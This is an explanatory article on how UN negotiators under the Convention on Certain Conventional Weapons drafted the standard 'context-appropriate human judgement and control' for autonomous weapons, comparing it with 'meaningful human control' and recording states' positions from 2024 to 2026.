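# "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

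## The Geneva talks and the earlier terms for human control

"Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a standard for how far people must direct weapons that find and strike targets by themselves. Government experts drafted it in Geneva between 2024 and 2026, in a group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. They assembled this formula from older terms as a compromise. Campaign groups and many states had asked for "meaningful human control", while the United States used "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the United Kingdom "context-appropriate human involvement". On 4 September 2026 the group adopted by consensus a text that reworded the standard as "control and human judgement".

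### Autonomous weapons and the people who use them

Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes. The definitions in use are similar, though. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. ("Engage" here means attack.) A paper that the United States, the United Kingdom and four other states submitted to the Geneva group in 2023 used almost the same words but added "with lethal force". Article 36 (2023), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, saw no use in the addition because any weapon can kill.

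The American definition classifies a weapon by the operator's role in choosing the target, however simple or advanced the machine. A system that can strike without further input counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if a soldier launches it at a tank he has chosen. The department accepts a specific formation of enemy tanks as a selection, but considers "a particular model of tank" too general.

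Suppose a commander sends out a weapon to search a district for six hours and strike any tank of a given model. The commander has chosen a description of the target, and the weapon's sensors and software will later match an object to it. The commander does not know in advance which object that will be, or when and where the strike will come. The weapon could strike a tank next to a school, or a bus that the software mistakes for a tank. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, write that such outcomes are harder to foresee when the weapon is less predictable, reliable and transparent, when the environment is more complex, and when the weapon operates over a wider area and for longer.

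Another worry is that a person may supervise a weapon in name only. An officer at a console might formally decide on every strike by approving what a computer proposes, but have only a few seconds for each and no other information. In a working paper for the Geneva group, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said that supervision requires the operator to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene, and have a communication link or physical controls for doing so.

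Both worries bear on the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (IHL), especially three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes verifying the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Somebody has to make these assessments with some knowledge of the actual place and time. Roff and Moyes infer from the rule of precautions, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, that its drafters meant people to use their judgement on each attack.

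### The expert group and the rule of consensus

CCW members began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, at informal meetings of experts. In 2017 a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over. Its cautious early mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" (Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*). Any CCW member may take part, and 73 did in 2022, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. The ICRC and campaign groups also attend.

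The group decides by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes only if no participating state objects. A single government can therefore remove a sentence that all the others want. Delegates who disagree on substance tend to look for words that each of them can accept under their own interpretation, such as "appropriate", and they drop the sentence if they find none.

The draft report before the delegates in July 2022 had paragraphs on human judgement and control, but much of this text was cut. Moyes (2022) described the substance on 26 July in *Comments by Richard Moyes, Article 36*, saying that operators need to understand what will trigger the weapon, including things they do not intend to hit, and must limit the area and duration of its use enough to make real legal judgements. Three days later the Group of Governmental Experts (2022) adopted a report with a single sentence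 on what the people involved must do, which said that those who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The group also recorded the options on which its members remained split, from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, many states and observers attributed that year's opposition, especially Russia's, to a politically motivated reluctance to let the CCW achieve anything of substance on these weapons. Some again asked whether the CCW was the right forum.

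### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and put it forward in a 2013 briefing on British policy. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) gives the full wording as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Governments, researchers and campaigners took up the phrase in different senses, often leaving out "over individual attacks".

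In their April 2016 briefing paper for CCW delegates, Roff and Moyes derive the requirement from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force "without any human control whatsoever". The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

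The adjective was a placeholder. Roff and Moyes often write "human control" for the same idea, and explain that "meaningful" mainly signals that policymakers still have to define the concept together. As a start they offer four elements of control over any technology:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
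- A person sets the process going while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible.
- Identifiable people answer for the result.

Some of this is less strict than the phrase may suggest. Roff and Moyes accept that when a system works faster than people can, another system or process may intervene, and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days.

The words "over individual attacks" are the stricter part. "Attack" is a term of IHL, and Roff and Moyes place it at the tactical level, the lowest at which someone must apply legal judgement. A general's order to clear a region would therefore not be enough, and a weapon could not go on from one attack to the next without a person's order. They concede that the law does not fix the size of an attack. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and the law leaves partly open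 how far apart those objects may be and how long the attack may last. A weapon that can hit scattered objects of one type makes the question harder, because the wider the attack, the less the commander knows about each place the weapon will strike.

By the end of the decade, part of the discussion had moved on to how much human control was needed. SIPRI (2020) and the ICRC, which had held an expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, asked "what type and degree of human control is required in practice".

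### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American term is slightly older. It comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed on 21 November 2012. The directive required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". When the department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, it kept this sentence and changed only "shall" to "will".

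This is a design requirement, and the department backs it with tests and reviews. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame that fits the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or obtain more input. The 2023 version requires the geographic area to fit those intentions too. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The department exempts some systems from that review, such as those that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

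The department has not specified how much judgment is appropriate. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" because the right level can differ across weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. The research service adds that "judgment" refers to broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

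The directive is under revision. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, and the January 2023 version is still the latest publicly known.

Congress may also write the phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in a draft defence bill that it finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The article notes that the term has so far lacked a clear definition. The committee tried to make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. Operators would also need adequate monitoring data,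 and the system would have to keep records of its target selection.

### "Context-appropriate human involvement"

The British phrase was the last of these terms to appear. Ministers were using it in answers to Parliament by January 2022, when UNA-UK (2022), a British association that supports the United Nations, wrote to the government in protest. Britain had earlier declared that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons and had "no intention of developing them". UNA-UK complained that the government now promised only that the armed forces would retain "context-appropriate human involvement" when they deploy lethal force.

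The formal policy followed in June 2022, when the UK Ministry of Defence said in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* that any weapon that finds, chooses and strikes targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This could be real-time supervision or control through "the setting of a system's operational parameters". The ministry gave the example that a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. People would then be involved by setting the system's limits beforehand.

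An annex to the policy declared weapons without such involvement unacceptable. In *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the government's recognition that there should be a limit, but complained that it gave little detail. The detail was still missing in September, when the ministry was asked in a parliamentary question how it planned to develop the concept so that officers would know which weapons and uses were acceptable (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). The ministry's stated approach was to determine the scope of human involvement case by case.

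The UK Ministry of Defence later combined the campaigners' phrase with its own in Joint Service Publication 936, its rules for AI in defence. The publication bases the ministry's policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise "through context-appropriate human involvement". In British usage, then, involvement is the means of achieving control, and it may end before the weapon starts to search for targets.

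### What the group had agreed by 2023

The group reached no consensus on any of these terms, but in 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's members endorsed that November. Under one principle, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another deals with "human-machine interaction", an expression vague enough for every delegation to accept. This interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life and should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. When deciding how much interaction a weapon needs, states should consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics. With this principle, the group accepted that the human role varies with context, but it did not use the word "control".

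Meanwhile, the words "control" and "judgement" were appearing together. In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules and warned of a "loss of human control and judgement in the use of force". Amoroso and Tamburrini quote this warning in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Moyes also used both words in his remarks on the 2022 draft.

In its May 2023 report, the group went further than the year before. It concluded that states must not use any of these weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and that compliance requires control over them. It also said that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of the operation, and train and instruct the operators. People can do most of this before the weapon is running. The group did not describe control as "meaningful" or "appropriate",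 and it did not settle how much control a state needs or what form it should take.

In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the group a new mandate, under which it had to agree by consensus on what an instrument should contain, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration with no legal force, so governments that wanted opposite outcomes could work on the same draft. The members asked the group to finish, preferably before the end of 2025, and to report to the treaty's next review conference, in 2026.

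## How the phrase was drafted and what it asks of a state

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group in these years. He worked with a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. By November 2024 it had five numbered boxes. Box I describes LAWS, Box II deals with existing IHL, Box III with prohibitions and restrictions, Box IV with further measures and Box V with accountability. Delegations argued about both the wording of the phrase and which box it belonged in.

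### The wording from July 2024 to May 2025

In the draft of 26 July 2024, in den Bosch used two phrases for the human role. The description of LAWS had "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which is close to the British term, and the duties of states had "appropriate control and human judgement". The second phrase combined the group's earlier conclusions that human judgement is essential and that control is needed. Like them, it applied "human" only to "judgement".

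At the August session, many delegations wanted "human" before "control" as well, while others replied that the group had agreed only on "control" without a qualifier, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary* (2024). The following March, Pakistan explained why the word mattered. Its delegate told the group that the need for control was settled and the open question was "who or what" exercises it, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Without "human" before "control", a state could argue that a second computer supervising the weapon is enough.

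In November 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, merged the two phrases into "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Finland would have preferred "human involvement", but could accept "human control" if "context-appropriate" came before it. Norway preferred "meaningful human control", but called the new phrase a fair alternative. Its delegate said that "control" means the user can influence the system in a non-trivial way, and that "judgement" means the people with this influence think about the context. Pakistan added that a commander's judgement has no effect if the commander cannot intervene in what the weapon does. South Korea saw no consensus on "this long and complex term". It agreed with the United States on "control and human judgment", and offered "human judgment and control" as an alternative.

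The draft of 12 May 2025 used South Korea's alternative word order, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In den Bosch presented it in New York in a briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, where he explained that for most delegations the necessary level of judgement and control depended on the context. He gave no reason there for the new order. "Human" now comes directly before "judgement", and readers may or may not take it to cover "control" too. In den Bosch also asked where human intervention begins. He thought an operator who takes the device out of its box before use has "probably not" done enough.

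### Two deletions

The July 2024 draft expressly banned LAWS that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement". Because of the "or", the ban would have covered a weapon that lacked either. The November draft kept the ban in the new wording, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The campaigners at Article 36 observed in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* that Box III now paired a duty to ensure control with a prohibition where control is missing, and that this structure had wide support. The structure is a version of the two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the use of the rest.

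The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, no longer contains the ban. It still prohibits the use of LAWS that are incapable of complying with IHL, and a separate paragraph makes context-appropriate human judgement and control necessary for compliance. A lawyer could combine the two and conclude that a weapon without such control is illegal, but someone would have to make that argument for each weapon, and a state could answer that its system complies because it is well engineered. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, objected in January 2026 that the draft did not make clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition. It cared more about getting an explicit ban than about which term the group used in it.

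The other deleted clause required the effects of LAWS to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Roughly, users should be able to foresee what the weapon will do and rely on it to do that, and people should be able to reconstruct and understand a strike afterwards. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, finds similar words in non-binding principles for military AI, including those that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020 and NATO in 2021. That background left the clause open to objection. In August 2024 a few delegations wanted these notions removed because they are not intrinsic to IHL, and many others wanted a shared understanding of them first. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked for the clause to be restored, arguing that human control cannot be meaningful without these qualities.

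In den Bosch explained his December changes to observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that he had shortened Box III to avoid duplication, and had moved the formula there from Box II because Box II covers existing law and Box III covers obligations specific to LAWS. Australia had asked in March 2025 for the formula to be taken out of Box II, arguing that it is "not an existing IHL norm". Acheson records no separate reason for dropping the ban or the predictability clause.

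Duplication explains part of the second deletion, since the December draft prohibits the use of LAWS if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires, which covers much of "predictable". The draft also recommends testing and understandable interfaces. Nothing in it replaces "traceable", although investigators would need a record of the weapon's decisions after a strike went wrong.

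The clause later returned. In den Bosch revised Box III again during the March 2026 session, according to Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026). On the last day he announced that a first draft of the group's final report would include a further revision, and Russia asked to receive that draft at the very beginning of June (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, another automatic transcript). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July version of the report again required all four qualities. That version omitted a restriction on targets that was in the December draft.

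### "Must", "should" and "inter alia"

The December draft uses the phrase in three places. Paragraph 6 of Box III gives its purpose, which is to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law, particularly IHL. Control is therefore a means of keeping attacks lawful, and a state needs only as much as that requires. A state with very accurate weapons may argue that it needs little. Human Rights Watch (2025) had criticised the May draft for this focus on IHL, because it left out human rights law and ethical concerns and because states will probably also use such weapons in law enforcement.

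Paragraph 7 then lists five measures, A to E, by which, "inter alia", states "should" ensure such judgement and control. In drafting of this kind, "must" creates an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The equivalent list of July 2024 began with "States must", so the duties had become weaker by the end of 2025. "Inter alia" ("among other things") leaves the list open, so a critic can argue that a state which has taken all five measures still has too little control, and the state can use the same words to defend different measures of its own.

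Paragraph 8 uses "must" again, but only for a duty to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures "into account" in design, development and use. A ministry that considers a measure and rejects it for stated reasons has arguably met that duty. IHL still binds the commander whatever verb the group chooses. A "must" in the rolling text creates no new legal obligation unless states put it into a treaty.

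### Measures A to E

**Measure A** concerns the chain of command. A state should operate LAWS under responsible command, and a person should assess the legal obligations, particularly those regarding the effects of the weapon identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Ethical considerations should also receive due regard. Commanders and their legal advisers would do this work mostly while planning and authorising a mission. The draft does not specify how often they must do it, so one assessment might cover a single strike or a whole night of strikes.

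**Measure B** is that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They do this mainly through limits on target types, duration and area, which the group had recommended in 2023, and a limit on the number of engagements the weapon can undertake on its own. The commander sets these limits before launch, and the designer must have built a weapon that keeps to them. None of the four limits has a figure, though some delegations had pressed the group in August 2024 to decide on specific limits.

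**Measure C** is mainly the designer's responsibility. Under the December version, the system should be unable to change its mission parameters "significantly" without human intervention, including through machine learning while it operates. The May 2025 version barred any change without "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which was circular because the measure was meant to explain what that phrase requires. The December version fixes this but gives no test for "significantly", and Acheson reports that observers raised concerns about the word in January 2026.

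**Measure D** requires that somebody can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. The designer provides the mechanism, and an operator may have to use it during the mission. The July 2024 text specified deactivation "by a human operator", but those words have since been removed. A weapon with a timer and no radio link would meet the measure. The text does not define "timely". Human Rights Watch pointed out that the control a kill switch provides depends on how long the operator has to intervene. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* cautioned against seeing such mechanisms as a solution in themselves.

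**Measure E** has two limits for the commander to set at the planning stage. The weapon should stay within "a defined perimeter", of whatever size, and states should use it only against "military objects". The second expression is odd because the IHL term is "military objectives". Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. Others, such as a bus carrying soldiers, become so through their purpose, use or location. The ICRC cites measure E as a restriction to objectives by nature, but the wording leaves this unclear. Taken literally, the wording also excludes attacks on people. Human Rights Watch still wanted a separate prohibition on LAWS that target people, which would be firmer than a "should".

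The formula appears for the third time in paragraph 3 of Box IV, which recommends context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle of LAWS". No list of measures follows, so its meaning before deployment depends on the box's other provisions. Under those provisions, states should review new weapons and important modifications for legality, test them in realistic simulations and train the people who will use them. They should also counter automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 36 suggested that control at the design stage can be understood as the designer making sure that somebody will be able to control the weapon in use.

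Box IV opens with "should" too, and with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots, in *Box IV* (2026), and Human Rights Watch both asked for those words to be deleted. Additional Protocol I already requires many states to review new weapons, and the opening could make that legal duty look optional.

### An invented example: a munition that hunts radars

The following case and its numbers are invented. A commander wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. She has four loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle over an area until they detect a target and then dive into it. They will search a square of desert 10 km on each side for 90 minutes, and they react only to the signal of one radar model. A reconnaissance drone has just spent 30 minutes surveying the square and found three such radars and a hamlet. A munition takes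 40 seconds from detection to impact.

- **A:** Before launch, the commander and her legal adviser assess whether the radars are lawful targets and whether the expected harm to the hamlet would be excessive.
- **B:** The limits are one type of target, 90 minutes, 100 square kilometres and four strikes, because each munition destroys itself. Within these limits, a radar on a lorry at 40 km/h can still cross the square from corner to corner in about 21 minutes, and it might stop in the hamlet.
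- **C:** The software may steer a munition around a storm. It may not add a second radar model or leave the square. If it lowers the match it demands from 95% to 85%, the answer depends on what "significantly" means.
- **D:** An operator can call off a dive by radio until five seconds before impact, which leaves at most 35 seconds to decide. A munition that finds nothing disarms itself after 90 minutes. Either feature would satisfy the measure.
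- **E:** The square is the perimeter, and a military radar is a military object on any reading.

The plan plausibly meets all five measures, although nobody chooses which radar each munition will strike.

If the square were 50 km on each side, it would be 25 times as large, and the same drone would need twelve and a half hours to survey it. By launch, the commander's oldest information would be half a day out of date. She could send 25 drones, or have an operator check each target on video before the dive. Measure B gives her a reason to take a step like these, but it doesn't specify when information becomes too old to be adequate.

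If the munitions search the same small square for nine hours, a survey that was current at launch may be out of date by the afternoon, when a family could have camped beside a radar. Human Rights Watch made this objection to limits set in advance. It argued that they lose value the earlier they are set, because proportionality has to be judged at the time of the specific attack. The commander could check the area again and renew her approval every 90 minutes, approving the mission six times instead of once. A less careful commander could approve it once and still claim to have followed measure A, since the draft doesn't limit how long an assessment remains valid.

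Changing the target from the radars to the lorries that supply them would make a bigger difference. A civilian lorry that the army has borrowed is a lawful target only through its use, and it may be back in civilian use an hour later. It looks the same to the sensor either way. The ICRC therefore wants targets limited to military objectives by nature, where the risk of striking something that has become civilian is much lower. On the ICRC's reading of measure E, the commander should not use the munitions against borrowed lorries at all. A looser reading would allow it, but someone would probably have to look at each lorry just before the strike. If she cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires, the prohibition in Box III applies and she must not launch.

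In these cases, human involvement has to increase the less the commander knows in advance. States agreed in 2019 to consider the context and the weapon's characteristics, but the draft has no scale for converting such factors into a number of approvals or a maximum search time. The state using the weapon decides these itself, so two armies with the same munition could reach different answers. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) observes that most policymakers and scholars agree on a requirement of this sort, even when it is unclear what it means in practice.

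Human Rights Watch also argued that the level of human judgement and control should determine whether a context is suitable for the weapon, "not the other way around". It compared the opposite view with earlier claims for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. Defenders of cluster munitions often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that had them later used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

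## How it compares with "meaningful human control"

The two standards share much of their content. Under both, a commander can exercise control by limiting where, when and against what a weapon may strike, and no one has to steer the weapon. They differ in their adjectives, the grounds for the requirement and the consequences of failing to meet it. "Meaningful human control" has no official text, so the middle column below follows the usage of campaign groups, chiefly Human Rights Watch. The right-hand column follows the draft of December 2025.

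| | "Meaningful human control" | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
|---|---|---|
| What the adjective measures | Whether the control has substance, which sets a minimum for every case | Whether judgement and control fit the circumstances, with no stated minimum |
| Grounds | IHL, human rights law and ethics | Compliance with international law, mainly IHL, with some regard for ethics |
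| A weapon that fails the standard | Campaigners want a ban if it inherently lacks such control | No express ban, unless the weapon cannot comply with IHL |
| Left undefined | How much control is meaningful | How much control each context requires |

### Law, ethics and the ban

Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty centred on a duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". The organisation chose "use of force" because the term appears in human rights law as well as in IHL, so the duty would bind police forces as well as armies. Article 36's original wording, "over individual attacks", used a term from IHL alone.

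Several states also wanted the Geneva draft to go beyond IHL. In March 2025, Mexico, Peru and Portugal referred to human rights law. Russia answered that the group had discussed the matter for over ten years without consensus and should keep to IHL, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 March. The Holy See was still objecting on 31 August 2026, when it told the group that its moral concerns were "much broader" than compliance with IHL (United Nations transcript).

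The reason for requiring human control matters most when a weapon is very accurate. If the only aim is to keep attacks lawful, such a weapon may need little control. *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (Varella, 2025) reports that the United States argued along these lines in March 2025, saying that if a computer's decision saves lives on the battlefield, using the computer is more ethical. Even if the machine performed very well, this argument would not persuade someone who thinks it is inherently wrong for a machine to apply force without human control.

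Varella also disputes the premise. She points out that militaries made similar promises of precision for drones, which then caused thousands of civilian casualties. This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it is weaker evidence for human control, since people have generally flown those drones and ordered the strikes.

States could attach a ban to either term. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (2016) called on states to ban weapons without meaningful human control, and a later Human Rights Watch report limits the proposed ban to systems that "inherently operate" without it. But the November 2024 draft attached a ban to "context-appropriate human control and judgement"; in den Bosch later removed the ban. States could restore it and keep the term "context-appropriate".

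### The case against "meaningful"

On 4 March 2025, Australia made the usual objection to "meaningful human control", calling the phrase "vague and subject to differing interpretations" and therefore of little help to a state that wants to know how to comply with IHL. Russia had said the day before that meaningful human control "is not a legal concept", and asked what less than meaningful control would be, according to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. The United States added that each country would decide for itself what is meaningful. It was speaking about the definition of LAWS, where the word "meaningful" would have made it unclear which weapons the text covered.

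Norway replied that the core meaning had become clear over the years, though the concept "remains a bit fuzzy around the edges". Austria and Germany explained the term by contrast with the "meaningless" involvement that everybody wants to exclude. Austria was concerned about "nominal human input", such as an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes. It thought the group's task was to give the word "meaningful" content by listing measures through which states can achieve such control.

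HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, writes that human control already has an implicit basis in international law in relation to accountability, which is one answer to the complaint that the concept has no place in law. IHL itself also relies on open-ended terms. Commanders have to apply the rule of proportionality, for example, even though nobody has fixed a number at which civilian harm becomes "excessive". The comparison is limited, because military lawyers have decades of practice with "excessive" and very little with "meaningful".

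The bigger problem is that Australia's argument applies equally to the compromise Australia supported. Russia asked the same kind of question about "context-appropriate", namely which control would fit a given context and which would not. Colombia had heard delegations say they did not understand the expression, and Japan wanted the term clarified separately for each part of the draft. The American directive has the same weakness, since the US government itself calls "appropriate" a flexible term.

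If vagueness is the problem, the consistent solution is to drop both adjectives and list the measures. The United States proposed this, saying it saw no need for a label if delegations could agree on a list. Norway thought there was a case for including both the concept and the measures, because the concept gives direction to the work on the measures. Human Rights Watch makes a more practical argument in its treaty proposal, that a general obligation can close unexpected loopholes and guide the interpretation of the other provisions. For example, Measure A sets no time limit on a commander's legal assessment, but if the text included a general duty of control, a critic could still argue that a month-old assessment is too old.

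A general standard can fill gaps, which is a good reason to keep one, but a standard that broad can also create duties that nobody negotiated. This explains why the United States has resisted one, warning of "potential conflicts with the existing standards in IHL".

### The case against "context-appropriate"

Critics of "context-appropriate" fear that it permits less human control. Austria said on 4 March 2025 that it "kind of weakens the word of human control", because it implies a spectrum with situations in which less control is needed. The Philippines found the formula "limiting and subjective" and proposed "human control and judgment in appropriate contexts" instead. This wording makes control the fixed requirement, so states have to choose contexts in which they can meet it rather than adjust control to the context. Human Rights Watch made the same argument two months later.

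In a hypothetical case, a navy releases an underwater drone in a remote part of the ocean and programs it to attack one class of submarine for three months. The navy argues that a single decision at launch is appropriate to the context because hardly any civilians go there. It has set a perimeter, a target type and a time limit, and the drone disables itself when the time is up. The plan meets the draft's measures if they are read generously. But the officer who releases the drone in March won't know what is in those waters in May, when a research submersible may be working there.

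The plan fails Roff and Moyes's test, which requires a person to start the process while the information about its context is still relevant. It would also fail a requirement of control over individual attacks, unless the whole three months counted as one attack. But the word "meaningful" alone would not stop the navy, which could say that its control was meaningful because it had chosen the limits with great care. The older standard is stricter here because of the explanations attached to it, and a treaty might not include those.

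Defenders of the formula reply that control has always depended on context. iPRAW, an international panel of researchers on the regulation of autonomous weapons, gave the example in 2019 of a system that can either shoot down incoming munitions or strike back at their source. iPRAW thought that the system's design and continued supervision could provide meaningful human control for the first use. Before a counterattack, even though the machine does the same thing, somebody would have to understand the situation where the fire came from and make a legal judgement about it. Article 36 told the group in March 2025 that it had always intended "meaningful human control" to depend on context. It regretted that the new formula lacked the "positive moral implication" of "meaningful", but thought the draft's later tests went a long way towards explaining what the formula requires.

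This answers part of the criticism. In iPRAW's example, the context changes the *kind* of control, and a person still has a substantial task in each case. Critics worry about the *amount* of control, and the formula sets no minimum beyond IHL, under which control may not fall so low that the user can no longer anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. How much protection this gives depends on who judges whether control has fallen too low, and under the draft that is the state using the weapon.

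Israel had the opposite fear, saying that "context-appropriate" could easily be understood as requiring constant, real-time control. The words do not seem to support that reading, but the objection shows how little the delegations agreed on what the term meant.

### Who wanted which term

At the March 2025 session, delegations argued openly about the adjectives, and the transcripts of 3 and 4 March record most of the positions. The wording under discussion was still "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Varella, who followed the session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that most participants wanted to keep this or something similar.

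Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Norway, Panama, Peru and the Philippines spoke in favour of "meaningful human control". Colombia, Panama and Peru are among 16 states whose joint draft of a new CCW protocol contains the phrase. Costa Rica said that meaningful human control was "not something that can be negotiated", while Panama recognised that the group was looking for a compromise. Austria and Ireland wanted to add "meaningful" and keep "context-appropriate".

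The United Kingdom and Finland preferred "context-appropriate human involvement", but both could accept the formula, the United Kingdom because it regards involvement as its way of ensuring meaningful human control. A day later the United Kingdom was less comfortable, as it had not heard delegations agree on what any of the labels meant. It suggested a sentence about control, human judgement and context that used none of the labels. Israel "strongly" objected to the formula. It preferred to delete the paragraph, but also proposed replacing the formula with "appropriate human involvement".

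Australia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland supported the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control" or could accept it. Australia and Switzerland called it a pragmatic compromise. Germany said it did not fully reflect the German position, which is built on human control. Sweden saw it as covering both the need for meaningful human control and the need to adapt to the area of operations.

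**Against it, besides Israel.** Russia, the United States and India all wanted different words, and their reasons conflict:

- Russia called human control "an absolute rule" and wanted the text to say just "human control". It considered judgement a part of control, and found both adjectives unnecessary.
- The United States denied that IHL requires human control as such, since software may lawfully control these weapons. It proposed "control and human judgment", which follows the group's reports of 2019 and 2023.
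- India wanted "context-appropriate human judgment", a term it considered broad enough to include command, control and oversight.

Shortening the formula to "human control" would have satisfied Russia but not the United States, which objected to that term. India wanted to keep the adjective but drop "control". In the debate on 3 March, China spoke about other paragraphs of the same box and took no position on the term.

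### The 42-state paper

On 5 September 2025, the last day of that year's second session, 42 states said they were ready to "move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) calls the statement one of the meeting's highlights. In a working paper dated 26 November, published by the United Nations (2025), the states noted a "growing convergence" on the formula and called it a key principle.

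Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Norway, Panama and Peru had all argued for "meaningful" in March, but they signed the paper supporting the compromise, as did Finland, France, Germany and Sweden. Pakistan, the most forceful advocate of human control in the March debate, signed too. None of the states that had opposed the formula did. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and South Korea did not sign, nor did China, the United Kingdom and Australia. The paper is good evidence that most supporters of the older term had accepted the compromise, but the group decides by consensus, so their support was not enough to secure the wording.

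Support for the text as a whole continued to grow. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate from the group's text. A state can do so without liking every phrase in it, so this figure does not measure support for the formula.

### Why supporters of the older term accepted the new one

On 4 March 2025 Austria told the group that the wording on the screen, which left out "meaningful", was already "a major concession", and a concession "also from our side". It asked other delegations to recognise how large a step this was for many of them. Norway was more relaxed about the change, although Norway's *1C*, a statement on conventional weapons, had called for "meaningful human control" at the UN as recently as 2023. Norway accepted that the older concept "has a lot of baggage". It also thought that "judgement" could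 convey some of what "meaningful" had conveyed, because an operator who merely presses a button when prompted does not exercise any judgement.

Some supporters believed the two phrases meant the same thing. Stop Killer Robots said in the March debate that "context-appropriate" may be an attempt to express the same content as "meaningful", although it still found the older phrase clearer. Human Rights Watch went further in January 2026, when it mentioned both standards and said that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". On this view, a treaty's value would depend on whether it contained firm limits and a ban, whichever phrase it used.

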